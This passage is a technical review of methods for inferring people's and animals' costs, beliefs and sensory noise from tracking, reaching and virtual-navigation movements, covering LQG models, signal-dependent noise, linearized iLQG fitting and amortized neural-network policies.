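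Straub and colleagues defended the gap by again pointing to disagreements between established methods. An early version of the paper cited hearing experiments in which people did better or worse than signal detection theory predicts when they switched from yes-or-no answers to forced choice. One experiment deviated from the prediction by a factor of 1.5 and another by a factor of 0.8. The paper's own average discrepancy was then 1.36, which fell inside this range. After a reviewer doubted that hearing experiments were relevant, Straub and colleagues removed the numbers but kept the argument. The corrected average is 2.39, which is well outside the range, so the comparison would not have supported their argument anyway.

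Their other explanations concern the faintest blob, where the mismatch is greatest. Simulated data showed no such mismatch, so they infer that the models lack some mechanism that matters when the target is hard to see. People might give up following a blob they can still barely locate. The visual system also averages over longer periods when contrast is low.

The first of these would distort the fits. The analysis assumes that effort cost is the same for every blob, so the control gain $L$ must be the same for all six. If people respond less vigorously to the faint blobs, the model can only account for this by lowering $K$, which means raising $\sigma$.

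There is some evidence that this happens. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* refitted the same 2015 recordings without requiring the control gains to be optimal, and found that people's gains fell as the target became harder to see. The abstract attributes the decline to noise in the tracker's own calculations, which grows with the sensory noise. People who are unsure of their estimates have reason to act on them cautiously. But a growing reluctance to make an effort would also lower the gains, and the gains alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

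None of this explains why the estimates are still more than twice too large for the easier blobs. Attention may be one reason, since a forced-choice trial demands a quarter of a second of concentration and a tracking trial in this experiment demanded 20 seconds. According to an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* for 2025, the perceptual noise in a fitted LQG model went down when researchers offered people larger rewards and went up when they added conflicting distractors. Larger rewards don't improve eyesight, so the fitted $\sigma$ must include something like attentiveness as well as the limits of vision, even when the method separates perceptual noise from motor noise.

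*A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* favors a different account, in which most of the noise arises early in vision and the motor system adds little. Participants followed targets with their gaze, and their estimated uncertainty about speed was no larger than in earlier judgment experiments. The targets moved more predictably than a random walk, which may have made them easier to follow. The comparison with judgments is also indirect, because the judgments came from different people in separate experiments.

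### Pointing fingers and following eyes

The two other data sets in the tracking paper have no forced-choice thresholds for comparison, but they show how well the models generalize to new situations. In the first, from the 2017 study, three people moved a cursor with a finger, and the size of the target's random steps varied between blocks. The subjective actor model fitted best for two of them. The bounded actor model fitted best for the third, so this person's behavior gave no reason to infer a false belief about the target.

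As a harder test than WAIC, Straub and Rothkopf fitted each model to four of the five step sizes and used it to predict behavior with the fifth. The subjective actor predicted best in every case except one step size for one person. Its estimates of $\sigma$ also varied least when a different step size was left out. Their standard deviation was 0.25 minutes of arc, compared with 0.52 for the Kalman filter and 0.60 for a basic LQG model. A person's eyesight shouldn't depend on how far the target jumps, so this stability is encouraging, but the estimates could still be consistently too high.

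The second data set, from the optic-flow study by Knöll and colleagues, includes one person, two macaques and a marmoset. The models had to change because the target drifted back toward the middle of the screen and had a real velocity. The analysis also assumed that the animals knew exactly where their eyes were pointing, much like the simplified tracker above. Models with an effort cost again outperformed those without one, and the model comparison favored the subjective actor.

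Eye movements take far less energy than arm movements, so it is a little surprising that effort should matter for them, but Straub and colleagues define the cost broadly enough to include mental effort. In practice, $c$ measures how much of the perceived gap a tracker leaves open, whatever the reason. Limits on how fast the eyes can smoothly follow a target could therefore produce the same fitted cost as effort.

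### Checking an inferred goal against an instruction

The trackers' true costs and beliefs are unknown in all of these studies. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) addressed this for one kind of cost in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* by telling people what to aim for.

Their task resembles balancing a pole. A cursor runs away from the center of a screen, and the player has to keep it from leaving the screen for six seconds by moving one hand sideways. The speed of the cursor is

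$$\dot{x} = \lambda\,(x + h),$$

where $x$ is the position of the cursor, $h$ is the position of the hand and $\lambda$ sets the difficulty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 3 and the cursor is 2 cm to the right. If the hand stays in the center, the cursor moves away at 6 cm per second and speeds up as it goes. If the hand moves 2 cm to the left, the cursor stops where it is. To bring the cursor back to the center, the hand has to go further, and at 3 cm to the left the cursor returns at 3 cm per second.

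A player can keep the cursor on the screen either by stopping it or by bringing it back. Sadeghi and colleagues built an optimal controller with a simple muscle, noisy senses and a delay of 50 milliseconds, and tested it with two cost functions. One penalized the cursor's distance from the center and the other penalized its speed. The two versions succeeded about equally often, but the one that penalized distance made larger hand movements relative to the cursor's and responded with a longer lag.

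Sadeghi and colleagues then asked six people to keep the cursor in the center and another six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The groups differed as the model had predicted. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the goal in a single trial from the typical size of the cursor's displacement and speed. They trained it only on simulated trials, of which it misclassified about 6%. When they applied it to the twelve players' trials, it assigned most trials in each group to the instructed goal.

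The researchers knew the right answer independently of their model, and the model's results mostly matched it, a kind of validation that the tracking fits lack. Varying the noise, delay and effort cost in the simulations did not reproduce the difference between the groups, so the classifier is less likely to have been responding to something other than the goal.

The results were less clear for uninstructed players, for whom the method was meant. The classifier's results suggested that one of two monkeys mostly controlled speed and the other mostly position, and that six uninstructed people also differed from one another. But many trials fell between the two patterns. One reviewer of Sadeghi and colleagues estimated that these might make up more than a third of all trials and saw no real evidence that players were switching between two goals. The players might have been pursuing a blend of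 the two, or something else. Another reviewer noted that the classifier assigned some of the instructed players almost equally to both goals.

Sadeghi and colleagues accept that a mixed goal is possible but say they chose to look for the two extremes. Their classifier can therefore only divide its confidence between those two goals. It would still label someone who only tries to keep the cursor away from the edges as a position controller, a speed controller or uncertain. The tracking models are more flexible because their effort cost can take any value, but they still assume that the tracker wants to minimize the squared distance to the target.

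The reviewers suggested disturbing the cursor during a trial, and in additional simulations, randomly displacing its starting position separated the two goals more clearly. Disturbing the cursor should also distinguish agents A and B. If the experimenter occasionally pushed it off course, each push would act like a motor error whose size and timing the analyst knew exactly. A would correct a third of it per step and B half, so the analyst would no longer have to infer this difference from the hand's own small errors.

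## Noise that grows with the signal, and nonlinear movement

The tracking models add the same amount of noise to every hand movement, whether large or small. The variability of real movements grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the motor command. The senses follow a similar rule, known as Weber's law, so people judge long distances less precisely than short ones. Limb movement is also nonlinear, because the position of the hand depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles.

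When noise grows with the command, people have a good reason to move gently. An analyst whose model omits this kind of noise will have to attribute their gentle movements to something else, most likely a dislike of effort.

### Why estimation and control no longer separate

An LQG agent can work out its Kalman gain without knowing its costs and its control gain without knowing the noise. This stops being true when noise depends on the signal. Take the one-dimensional agent that tries to close a gap, and suppose each movement now has an extra random error with a standard deviation of $\rho$ times the command. The control gain becomes

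$$L = \frac{S}{r + S + \rho^2\,(S + S_e)},$$

where $S$ is the future cost of a gap, as before, and $S_e$ is the future cost of an error in the agent's estimate. The new term sits next to the effort cost $r$ and has the same effect.

$S_e$ depends on the Kalman gain, because an agent that learns slowly from its observations takes longer to notice where a bad movement has left it. The Kalman gain also depends on $L$, because an agent that makes bigger movements creates more noise and has more reason to trust a new observation. In 2005 Emanuel Todorov published an approximate solution that holds the Kalman gains fixed while computing the control gains backward from the end of the movement, then holds the control gains fixed while computing the Kalman gains forward from the start. It repeats these two steps until neither set of gains changes.

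The table applies Todorov's equations to four agents with no effort cost ($r = 0$). The last column gives the effort cost at which an ordinary LQG agent would use the same control gain.

| Extra motor noise ($\rho$) | Observation variance | $K$ | $L$ | Effort cost of an LQG agent with the same $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
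| 0.5 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.7 |

An analyst who assumed constant noise would conclude that the last two agents dislike moving, and that the one with worse eyesight dislikes it more than twice as much. This suggests another possible reason people's control gains fell as the blob they were tracking became fainter. However, $L$ fell only from 0.68 to 0.52 when observation variance increased 45-fold. *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* also reports only a small interaction of this kind in simulated reaches, so the coupling may often be weak.

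In *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise*, Damiani, Anzai and colleagues found that the derivation of Todorov's 2005 algorithm wrongly assumes that the agent's estimates are unbiased. An analyst who uses the algorithm may therefore be comparing people with an agent that is not quite optimal. A companion abstract, *Improving optimal control and estimation for realistic noise models*, proposes finding the gains by gradient descent on the expected cost instead.

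### Keeping the likelihood Gaussian

Schultheis and colleagues built the first method for inferring costs under signal-dependent noise. They use Todorov's gains and the recursion for the linear case, in which the experimenter keeps a Gaussian belief about the agent's estimate. The new noise term is difficult to handle in this recursion. The agent's command is $-L\hat{x}_t$, so the extra error is a random number multiplied by $\rho L\hat{x}_t$, and the experimenter is uncertain about $\hat{x}_t$ too. A product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. It has more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance, and the next step would make its distribution even more complicated.

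Schultheis and colleagues restore a Gaussian at every step by moment matching, which means replacing the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. For the one-dimensional agent, the variance of the next gap becomes

$$1 + L^2\Sigma_t + \rho^2L^2\,(m_t^2 + \Sigma_t),$$

where $m_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and variance of the experimenter's belief about the agent's estimate. In the earlier worked example, with $L = 1/3$ and $\Sigma_t = 1/2$, the first two terms came to 1.056. If we keep that gain and set $\rho$ to 0.5, the new term adds only 0.04 when the agent thinks the gap is about 1. When the agent thinks it is about 6, the term adds 1.01 and nearly doubles the variance. The experimenter therefore expects bigger misses after bigger movements and treats them as weaker evidence.

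The approximation is worst when the experimenter cannot tell which way the agent means to move, but the movement and its noise are usually small in those cases. To check the approximation, Schultheis and colleagues simulated 10,000 reaches and compared their spread with the approximated spread. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0016, compared with 6.05 when they gave every movement the same average amount of noise.

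They then tested whether the method recovers known costs. A simulated arm with one joint had to bring a hand to a target, and its cost was

$$J = (x_T - x^*)^2 + (v\,\dot{x}_T)^2 + (f F_T)^2 + r\,\overline{u^2}.$$

The first term is the squared distance from the target at the end of the reach. The parameters $v$, $f$ and $r$ set the weights of the penalties on final velocity, final force $F_T$ and the average squared command. With 100 simulated reaches per fit, the typical error in these parameters was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale with the new method and 1.766 with a plain LQG model. If these are natural logarithms, the errors correspond to about 3% and a factor of almost six.

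A third version used plain LQG but set its constant noise to the true average level. Its error was 0.702, or a factor of two. This setting gives LQG an advantage, since a researcher with real data would not know the average noise without already knowing the parameters. The result is the most informative of the three because it shows that spreading the right total amount of noise evenly over the movement can still make the inferred costs badly wrong.

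Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey reaching from the center of a workspace to a target on the right. The recordings contained only the hand's position, so the experimenter's belief had to cover both the monkey's estimates and the hand's velocity and acceleration. Reaches simulated with the fitted costs looked much like the real ones.

That resemblance is weak evidence about the costs. In simulations where the experimenter recorded only position, the error rose from 0.021 to 0.11 for $v$ and from 0.031 to 0.26 for $f$, but the simulated paths hardly changed. Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different combinations of the two penalties produce nearly the same reach.

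They inferred only the costs and fixed the noise and dynamics in advance, arguing that movement researchers usually know these much better. An analyst could use their likelihood to fit the noise too. But when the noise is fixed, the accuracy of the inferred costs depends on the assumed noise, and their comparison with LQG shows how much that assumption can matter.

### Linearizing around the recorded movement

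Schultheis and colleagues still assume linear dynamics. In 2023 Straub and colleagues removed this restriction, using the fact that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. If a forearm of length 1 is raised 30° above the horizontal, the hand is 0.5 above the elbow. A straight-line approximation at that angle predicts the height after another 5° to within 0.002, but after another 40° it is off by 0.16. A linear model is therefore good enough if the noise and the agent's uncertainty cover only a small range of angles, even if the whole movement covers a large one.

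The standard way to control such an arm, iterative LQG or iLQG, starts with a guess at the movement. It approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around that guess, solves the resulting LQG problem, and simulates the solution to get a better guess. An analyst would have to repeat the whole cycle for every candidate $\theta$. Straub and colleagues avoid the iteration by linearizing around the person's recorded movement, which is already a good guess. One backward pass then gives an approximately optimal controller, and one forward pass gives the matching filter. Finally, the belief-tracking recursion runs forward through the recording to give the likelihood.

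Linearizing also requires the commands, which nobody recorded. Straub and colleagues estimate them by finding the command that would have taken the arm from each recorded state to the next without noise. They use these estimates only to choose where to linearize, and still treat the commands as hidden when computing the likelihood.

On the reaching task, a fit with the shortcut took 129 seconds, longer than the 103 seconds for a version that ran the full iLQG cycle and computed gradients only through its last round.

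For comparison, Straub and colleagues adapted a method based on maximum causal entropy (MCE), a standard approach in inverse reinforcement learning. An MCE agent sees the true state and is more likely to choose better actions, much like the softmax forager. The method therefore doesn't model blurry vision, and it treats all unexplained variation as randomness in the agent's choices or movements. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, over 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 simulated movements per set.

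| Simulated task | Belief tracking | MCE baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole on it | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These parameters are all positive, so an error above 1 must be an overestimate. In the walking task, half of the baseline's estimates were at least three times too large. But the medians combine costs with noise levels, and the baseline did especially badly on noise levels, which MCE methods usually do not try to estimate, so its disadvantage on costs alone is smaller than it appears in the table. The 41% error on the cart is fairly large, given that the simulated agents used the same iLQG controller that the analyst assumed. Straub and colleagues did not fit any real movements.

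### Walking to the lamp

A person who crosses a dark room to stand by a lamp may like the light or may only want to see where they are. Straub and colleagues tested whether their method could distinguish these two motives in a simple version of this problem, the light-dark domain. A reviewer of an earlier draft had guessed that the method could not do this.

An agent moves around a flat space and has to be at a target after 50 steps. A light shines at horizontal position 5, and the agent's view of its own position gets worse with horizontal distance from it:

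$$y_t = x_t + \sigma\,|x_{t,1} - 5|\,\eta_t.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the observation noise has a standard deviation of 1 at a distance of five units and 0.2 at a distance of one. A single look from close to the light is therefore worth 25 looks from far away. The agent minimizes

$$J = (x_T - p)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[\tfrac12 u_t^2 + w\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2\right],$$

where $p$ is the target and $w$ measures how much the agent likes being near the light for its own sake.

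Here the agent can choose how well it sees. Straub and colleagues simulated 100 walks by an agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $w = 0$. It went toward the light, away from the target, found out where it was, and then turned back to the target. An LQG agent with $w = 0$ would never make this detour, because nothing it does can improve its view.

Both methods located the target from the recorded walks. Belief tracking also gave values close to the true $\sigma$ and $w$, so an analyst would correctly conclude that the agent had poor vision and no special interest in the light. The MCE baseline got $\sigma$ wrong and attributed the detour to a preference for the bright side of the room. This was the only explanation available because the baseline assumes that the agent always knows its position, and such an agent has no use for a light.

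The two explanations predict different behavior in a new situation, such as an evenly lit room. The agent with poor vision would walk straight to the target, while an agent that liked the lamp would still go to the lamp first.

The average path cannot answer the question, because in further simulations, adding a liking for the light hardly changed the path of an agent that already planned to go there for information. The analyst has to rely on the scatter, since an agent with poor vision makes larger errors in the dark. Agents that skipped the light also ended up more scattered around the target.

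This example shows the baseline at its worst. When Straub and colleagues repeated the test with 100 settings of $\sigma$, $w$ and the target, the two methods estimated $w$ about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target more accurately but still failed completely on $\sigma$. All of these agents liked the light at least a little ($w$ ranged from 0.01 to 1), so the repetition did not include agents that don't like it at all, for which wrongly inferring a liking is most misleading. These results suggest that an analyst who ignores an agent's uncertainty can mistake information seeking for a desire, but will not always do so.

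### Where the approximations fail

Straub and colleagues' method requires the agent's belief to be roughly Gaussian, and they expect inaccurate results when it isn't. For example, someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the hall has a belief with two peaks, and a Gaussian would put the most likely location somewhere between the two rooms. They also doubt that the method can handle a task that iLQG cannot solve, though analysts can sometimes train a neural network to act as the agent instead. When the model has many parameters, the search for the best fit may stop at a local optimum, or several parameter settings may explain the data equally well.

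People can steady a joint by tensing opposing muscles at the same time, which makes it stiffer without turning it. LQG models cannot represent this strategy well, because stiffness multiplies the position of the joint instead of adding to it. In *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, Berret and Jean (2026) model an optimal controller that plans both muscle activity in advance (feedforward) and its responses to noisy, delayed sensory signals (feedback).

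They first had it balance a forearm in an unstable position for five seconds, with delays of 50 milliseconds for the sense of joint position and 100 for vision. When they increased the sensory noise or the delays, the best strategy shifted from correcting errors to stiffening the joint. In simulated reaches with six muscles, stiffening was greatest when the controller had no vision and a force pushed the hand away from its path, as in experiments with people.

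Berret and Jean describe their framework as compatible with inverse optimal control but have not used it for that purpose. Their result makes it harder to infer effort from hand movements. A person who tenses both muscles works hard while the hand barely moves, so a researcher using a model without stiffness could mistake that person's weak corrections for a dislike of effort. Recordings of muscle activity would help to rule out this mistake.

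### How reliable are inferred movement costs?

Most studies of the costs behind human movement use simpler models without sensory noise. Researchers list candidate costs, such as energy or joint acceleration, and look for the weights that best reproduce a recorded movement. In the usual bilevel method, an outer loop proposes weights and an inner loop computes the best movement for those weights. This often takes several days, according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

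Many researchers therefore took a shortcut. An optimal movement satisfies equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, so they chose the weights for which the recorded movement came closest to satisfying them. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* examined this shortcut in simulations at different noise levels. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite those simulations as evidence that an error of 0.1° in the joint angles is enough to give very different weights. They add that few studies using the shortcut checked whether their weights would reproduce the movement.

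Bečanović and colleagues' own method searches for the weights and the movement together, requiring the movement to satisfy the equations exactly while staying as close as possible to the recording. On a simulated two-joint reach it took 0.5 seconds, 15 times faster than a bilevel fit, and it reproduced the movement well even with several degrees of noise. At some noise levels, though, it found the wrong weights despite reproducing the path correctly. They attribute this to candidate costs that favor similar movements, such as penalties on joint velocity and on jerk. They tested one simulated movement at a time and hope that fitting several together will help.

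The list of candidate costs is another weak point. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* that earlier methods assume some mixture of these costs explains the data. According to *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026), noise in the recording changes the statistics from which an analyst infers the cost. The paper's goal is an estimator that approaches the true cost as data accumulate.

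In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 15 people pointing at a bar from five starting postures to test whether a single cost function could predict everyone's movements. They used seven candidate costs and let the weights change during the reach. Penalties on joint acceleration dominated, especially near the start and the end. In an earlier study of reaching, described in the opening section, energy was the most important cost.

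Mehrdad and colleagues report that the shared cost function reduced the average joint-angle error by 27%, from 15.4° to 11.2°, compared with fixed weights fitted to each person. The 11.2° seems to be a copying error, because it appears as the overall result for two analyses and exactly matches the result for one posture in a third. Averaging the published results for the five postures gives about 12.5°, an improvement of roughly a fifth.

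That is still impressive for one function that uses no information about the individual, and the researchers fitted it to only 75 of the roughly 1,500 reaches. The result is good evidence that people reach in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they share a cost, because the weights change every two samples. The function has seven adjustable numbers for each pair of samples, which contains only four joint angles. A robot can use such a function to predict where a hand is going even if it doesn't describe what people care about. To show that it does, a scientist would need to show that the same weights also predict a different kind of movement.

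## Training one neural-network policy for many possible internal models

An analyst judging a candidate setting of $\theta$ has to know how an agent with those beliefs and costs would act. For an LQG agent, the analyst can find this by solving two Riccati equations, and for the forager with two boxes, by running a standard planning algorithm. Steering through a virtual landscape is harder because the task is continuous and nonlinear. Researchers often train a neural network by trial and error to find good behavior in such tasks, but each training run covers one setting of $\theta$. In one simulated test, Kwon and colleagues adjusted $\theta$ 400 times for each of 20 agents. Training a new network for every adjustment would have meant 8,000 training runs, or eleven months if each run took an hour.

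Kwon and colleagues instead train one pair of networks and give them $\theta$ as an extra input. This amortized policy needs training only once and then gives near-optimal actions for any setting of $\theta$ in the family. The idea goes back to Daptardar's master's thesis, *The Science of Mind Reading* (2018). A reviewer of Kwon and colleagues' paper noted that fitting rewards and beliefs together usually means solving one hard optimization problem inside another, and called this way around it "clever and elegant".

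### Training the agents

The test case is a task called catching fireflies. A target, the firefly, blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual landscape, and the subject earns a reward by steering to where it was and stopping close enough. The ground has no lasting landmarks, so subjects have to use optic flow, which gives them only a noisy sense of their speed, to work out how far they have gone. The parameters in $\theta$ include noise levels, rewards and two gains, which describe how fast the subject thinks a given push on the controls will move them forward and turn them.

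The agent's belief about where it is relative to the firefly is a Gaussian, which it updates with an extended Kalman filter. This filter treats the nonlinear task as approximately linear around the current estimate, then works like an ordinary Kalman filter. Kwon and colleagues also tried particle filters, which represent a belief as a set of guesses and so let it take any shape. They found the Gaussian approximation reasonable for this task.

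The actor network takes the belief and $\theta$ and returns an action. The critic network takes the belief, the action and $\theta$ and estimates $Q$, the long-run value of that action. Deep deterministic policy gradient trains both networks at the same time.

Each training episode begins with a fresh random $\theta$. At every step the actor picks an action, the simulated world changes, and the agent gets a reward and a noisy observation, which it uses to update its belief. The training program then moves the critic's estimate toward

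$$r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(b_{t+1},\, \text{Actor}(b_{t+1};\theta);\,\theta\big),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of acting on the new belief. It also adjusts the actor in whatever direction would, according to the critic, have made the action more valuable.

During training, the simulated world follows $\theta$ too. An agent that thinks its joystick is twice as powerful as it really is trains in a world where this is true and learns the best policy for that world. The analyst then compares the agent with a subject in the real task, where $\phi$ determines what happens. The method therefore produces agents that are rational given their beliefs but not optimal in the real task.

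The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 for every agent and is not part of $\theta$, so a reward 15 steps away is worth 86% of an immediate one. If a subject discounts future rewards more steeply than that, the analyst will have to explain the difference by a cost or belief instead.

### Fitting a recording

The experimenter records states and actions but not the subject's observations. Kwon and colleagues deal with this using Monte Carlo expectation-maximization. It resembles the fitting loop for the forager, but the analyst averages over random samples of what the subject might have seen instead of computing the probability of every belief. For each sample, the analyst draws a noisy observation at every step, runs the extended Kalman filter to get the beliefs, and uses the actor to find what an agent with those beliefs would do. The analyst then moves $\theta$ a small step uphill on

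$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log O\big(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta\big) + \log \pi\big(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $l$ numbers the samples. The first term measures how probable the sampled observations are, and the second how well the recorded actions fit the resulting beliefs. Since $\theta$ is an input to the actor, software can compute the slope automatically.

The second term is a problem because the policy is deterministic. Kwon and colleagues define it as a delta function, which puts all the probability on the best action, so a recorded action that differs even slightly has zero probability. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem for the forager with their softmax rule.

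To get a usable slope, the analyst has to replace the spike with a distribution of some width $\omega$. A Gaussian centered on the actor's output is the natural choice:

$$\log \pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta) = -\frac{\big(a_t - \text{Actor}(b_t;\theta)\big)^2}{2\omega^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Fitting then means minimizing the squared difference between the subject's actions and the model's. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies what distribution replaces the spike or how wide it is. The width matters because it determines how much of a subject's variability the analyst attributes to the choice of action and how much to sensory noise.

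### Beliefs that change with the parameters

For the forager, the quantity to maximize had another term, which measured how well each belief followed from the one before. Kwon and colleagues drop this term, arguing that the belief update is deterministic, so the term does not depend on $\theta$ once the beliefs have been sampled.

But a deterministic update still depends on $\theta$, so two agents with different parameters who see the same things will end up with different beliefs. If the analyst holds the sampled beliefs fixed while changing $\theta$, any parameter that affects behavior only through the belief update drops out of the fit. For example, the reference tracker from the opening section and the one who thinks the dot is sluggish have equally good eyesight and the same control gain of 1. They differ only in how they update their estimates, so given the same estimate, they make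 the same movement. With the beliefs held fixed, the formula would give both trackers the same score on any recording, and the analyst could not detect the false belief.

Keeping the term would not help either. If the update is deterministic, beliefs computed under one $\theta$ are generally impossible under any other, so the fit could never move from its initial $\theta$. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem because their forager's beliefs changed partly at random.

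The solution is to treat only the observations as hidden and recompute the beliefs whenever $\theta$ changes. The paper's pseudocode improves on the preceding derivation by recomputing them with the current $\theta$ on every pass. As long as the software also computes gradients through the belief updates, the false belief affects the predicted actions and the analyst can detect it.

### Observations that ignore what the subject did

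The derivation's method for sampling observations is also better than the pseudocode's. In the derivation, the analyst draws observations in proportion to their probability given both the states and the actions. If a subject veered left, for example, the firefly should seem to be on the left in most samples. The pseudocode draws each observation from $O(o_t\mid s_t;\theta)$, which is not conditioned on the actions. Kwon and colleagues' appendix shows that the method is guaranteed to work toward the true likelihood only if the samples take all the recorded data into account.

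An example (not from the paper) shows how this can affect an estimate of noise. A subject glimpses a target and points exactly to where it seemed to be. The true perceptual uncertainty $\sigma$ is 2. The analyst initially guesses that $\sigma$ is 1 and uses an action width $\omega$ of 0.5.

| How the analyst draws the observations | Estimate of $\sigma$ after one update | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
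| Using the target and where the subject pointed | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| Using the target alone, then holding them fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Using the target alone, and rescaling them as $\sigma$ changes | Below 1 | 0 |

Only the first method estimates the noise from the scatter of the subject's pointing. Its estimate ends slightly below 2 because the analyst attributes a little of the scatter to the action width. With the second method, the analyst generates observations with a standard deviation of 1 and then finds that 1 explains them best. With the third, the estimate collapses because less noise makes the sampled observations more probable and brings the model's pointing closer to the subject's on average.

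In the firefly task, unlike in this example, noise also changes the agent's average path, because an agent with noisy senses relies less on each observation. Even samples drawn without regard to the actions therefore carry some information about $\sigma$. But scatter is sometimes the only thing that distinguishes two explanations, as with the slow trackers. The analyst could recover the information in the scatter by giving more weight to samples that explain the recorded actions well.

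### What the simulated test covered

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated subjects, using 500 trajectories (one per firefly) of about 5 to 15 time steps each, and 50 samples of the hidden observations. (Their list of settings gives 500 as the length of a trajectory, presumably by mistake.) They report that the estimates closely matched the true parameters. The plots show this for the forward gain, the turning gain and one parameter of the reward function, but not for any noise parameter, which the worked example suggests may be hard to estimate.

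When reviewers asked how much data the method needs, Kwon and colleagues fitted 20 agents using 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, with 10 samples each. The error in the two gains fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so ten times as much data cut it to about a third. They plotted these errors on an axis marked from 1% to 3%. Real subjects complete hundreds of trials, which should be plenty for estimating gains.

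The paper contained no data from animals or people and no comparison with another method. Kwon and colleagues explained the missing comparison by saying that no other algorithm could solve the problem in continuous tasks. One reviewer asked for at least one real data set, and another asked for a test in a standard environment. A third asked whether the method predicted held-out behavior better than an earlier, simpler model of the firefly task. Kwon and colleagues answered that their model essentially contained the earlier one, which did not address control, and that standard benchmarks for continuous POMDPs did not yet exist. The third reviewer accepted that matching the earlier model would mainly be a sanity check, but still considered the paper borderline without real data. The meta-review praised the work but listed the experiments as the paper's one important weakness.

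A test on a linear task would have been useful. The paper calls applying the method to linear systems trivial, and the exact optimal policy is known for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, so comparing the trained networks with that policy would have shown how accurate they were.

### How a flaw in the network becomes a false preference

That accuracy matters because the analyst treats the network's actions as optimal. The one-dimensional agent from the likelihood section closes a third of the gap it perceives because its effort cost is 6. If the trained network's control gain is 5% too low at every setting, a real subject who behaves optimally with an effort cost of 6 will move more than the network does at that setting. The analyst will match the subject to a setting whose optimal gain is 0.351 and conclude that their effort cost is 5.3, which is 12% too low. For a subject who hardly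 minds moving, with a true cost of 0.25, the estimate would be 0.17, about a third too low.

More data will not correct this error. It will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value.

The simulated test probably could not reveal such flaws, because the simulated subjects seem to have come from the same trained family as the candidates. If so, both would share any excess caution, and the estimates would still come out right. A stricter test would train a separate network from scratch for each of a few settings and use those networks as the subjects.

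### Trained policies and linearization compared

The linearization of Straub and colleagues needs no training, because the analyst solves an approximate control problem directly around each recorded movement.

| | Trained policy | Linearization |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter must record | States and actions | States |
| Treatment of hidden observations | Average over random samples | Gaussian formula |
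| Form of the policy | Nonlinear, the same at every time step | Linear near the recorded movement, can change over time |
| Form of the reward | Can be all-or-nothing | Needs a good quadratic approximation |
| Work for a new $\theta$ | Run the networks | Solve a linearized problem |
| Work for a new task | Train new networks | Write down new equations |

The method requires a record of the actions. This is easy to get in the firefly task, where the computer logs every joystick movement, but it would be difficult in reaching, where the muscle commands are hidden.

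The reward in the firefly task is another reason to use a trained policy. The agent earns the full reward if it stops within the permitted distance of the firefly and nothing otherwise. Far from the firefly, a small change of path doesn't change the reward, so a quadratic approximation there would be flat and give the agent no reason to move. To use linearization, the analyst would have to substitute a smoother goal, such as minimizing the squared distance to the firefly.

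Straub and colleagues point out that Kwon and colleagues assume a policy that doesn't change over time. An agent with such a policy cannot hurry as a deadline approaches unless the remaining time is one of its inputs. The linearized agent can, but it plans for a fixed number of steps. In the firefly task the subject decides when to stop, so an analyst using the linearized agent would have to treat the length of each trial as given.

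The two methods could also be combined. Straub and colleagues say that their likelihood could in principle use any controller with a differentiable policy, but that only experiments can show whether linearizing such a policy would be accurate enough. A trained actor is such a controller, and it would give the analyst a nonlinear policy while still letting them learn from the scatter in the recording without drawing samples. Another option is to train a separate network on simulated recordings to estimate $\theta$ directly from behavior. This would avoid needing a formula for the probability of an action, but any flaw in the policy would still affect the estimates. Researchers have also trained networks for single-decision tasks, where the agent has no belief to carry from one step to the next.

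After the method had been fitted to monkeys, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 14 people with autism and 25 without. The model has ten parameters, so trying every combination of just three values for each would have meant solving 59,049 control problems. Six of the parameters are noise levels or initial uncertainties, which the plots from Kwon and colleagues' simulated test did not cover, so their estimates call for more caution than those of the gains.

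## Mistaken beliefs about speed and control in virtual navigation

Kwon and colleagues tested their method only on simulated agents doing the firefly task, but researchers had already been giving the task to people and monkeys, who see the target for a second or less and steer with a joystick. The optic flow comes from small triangles scattered on the ground, each of which disappears after about a quarter of a second and reappears somewhere else. Path integration means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements.

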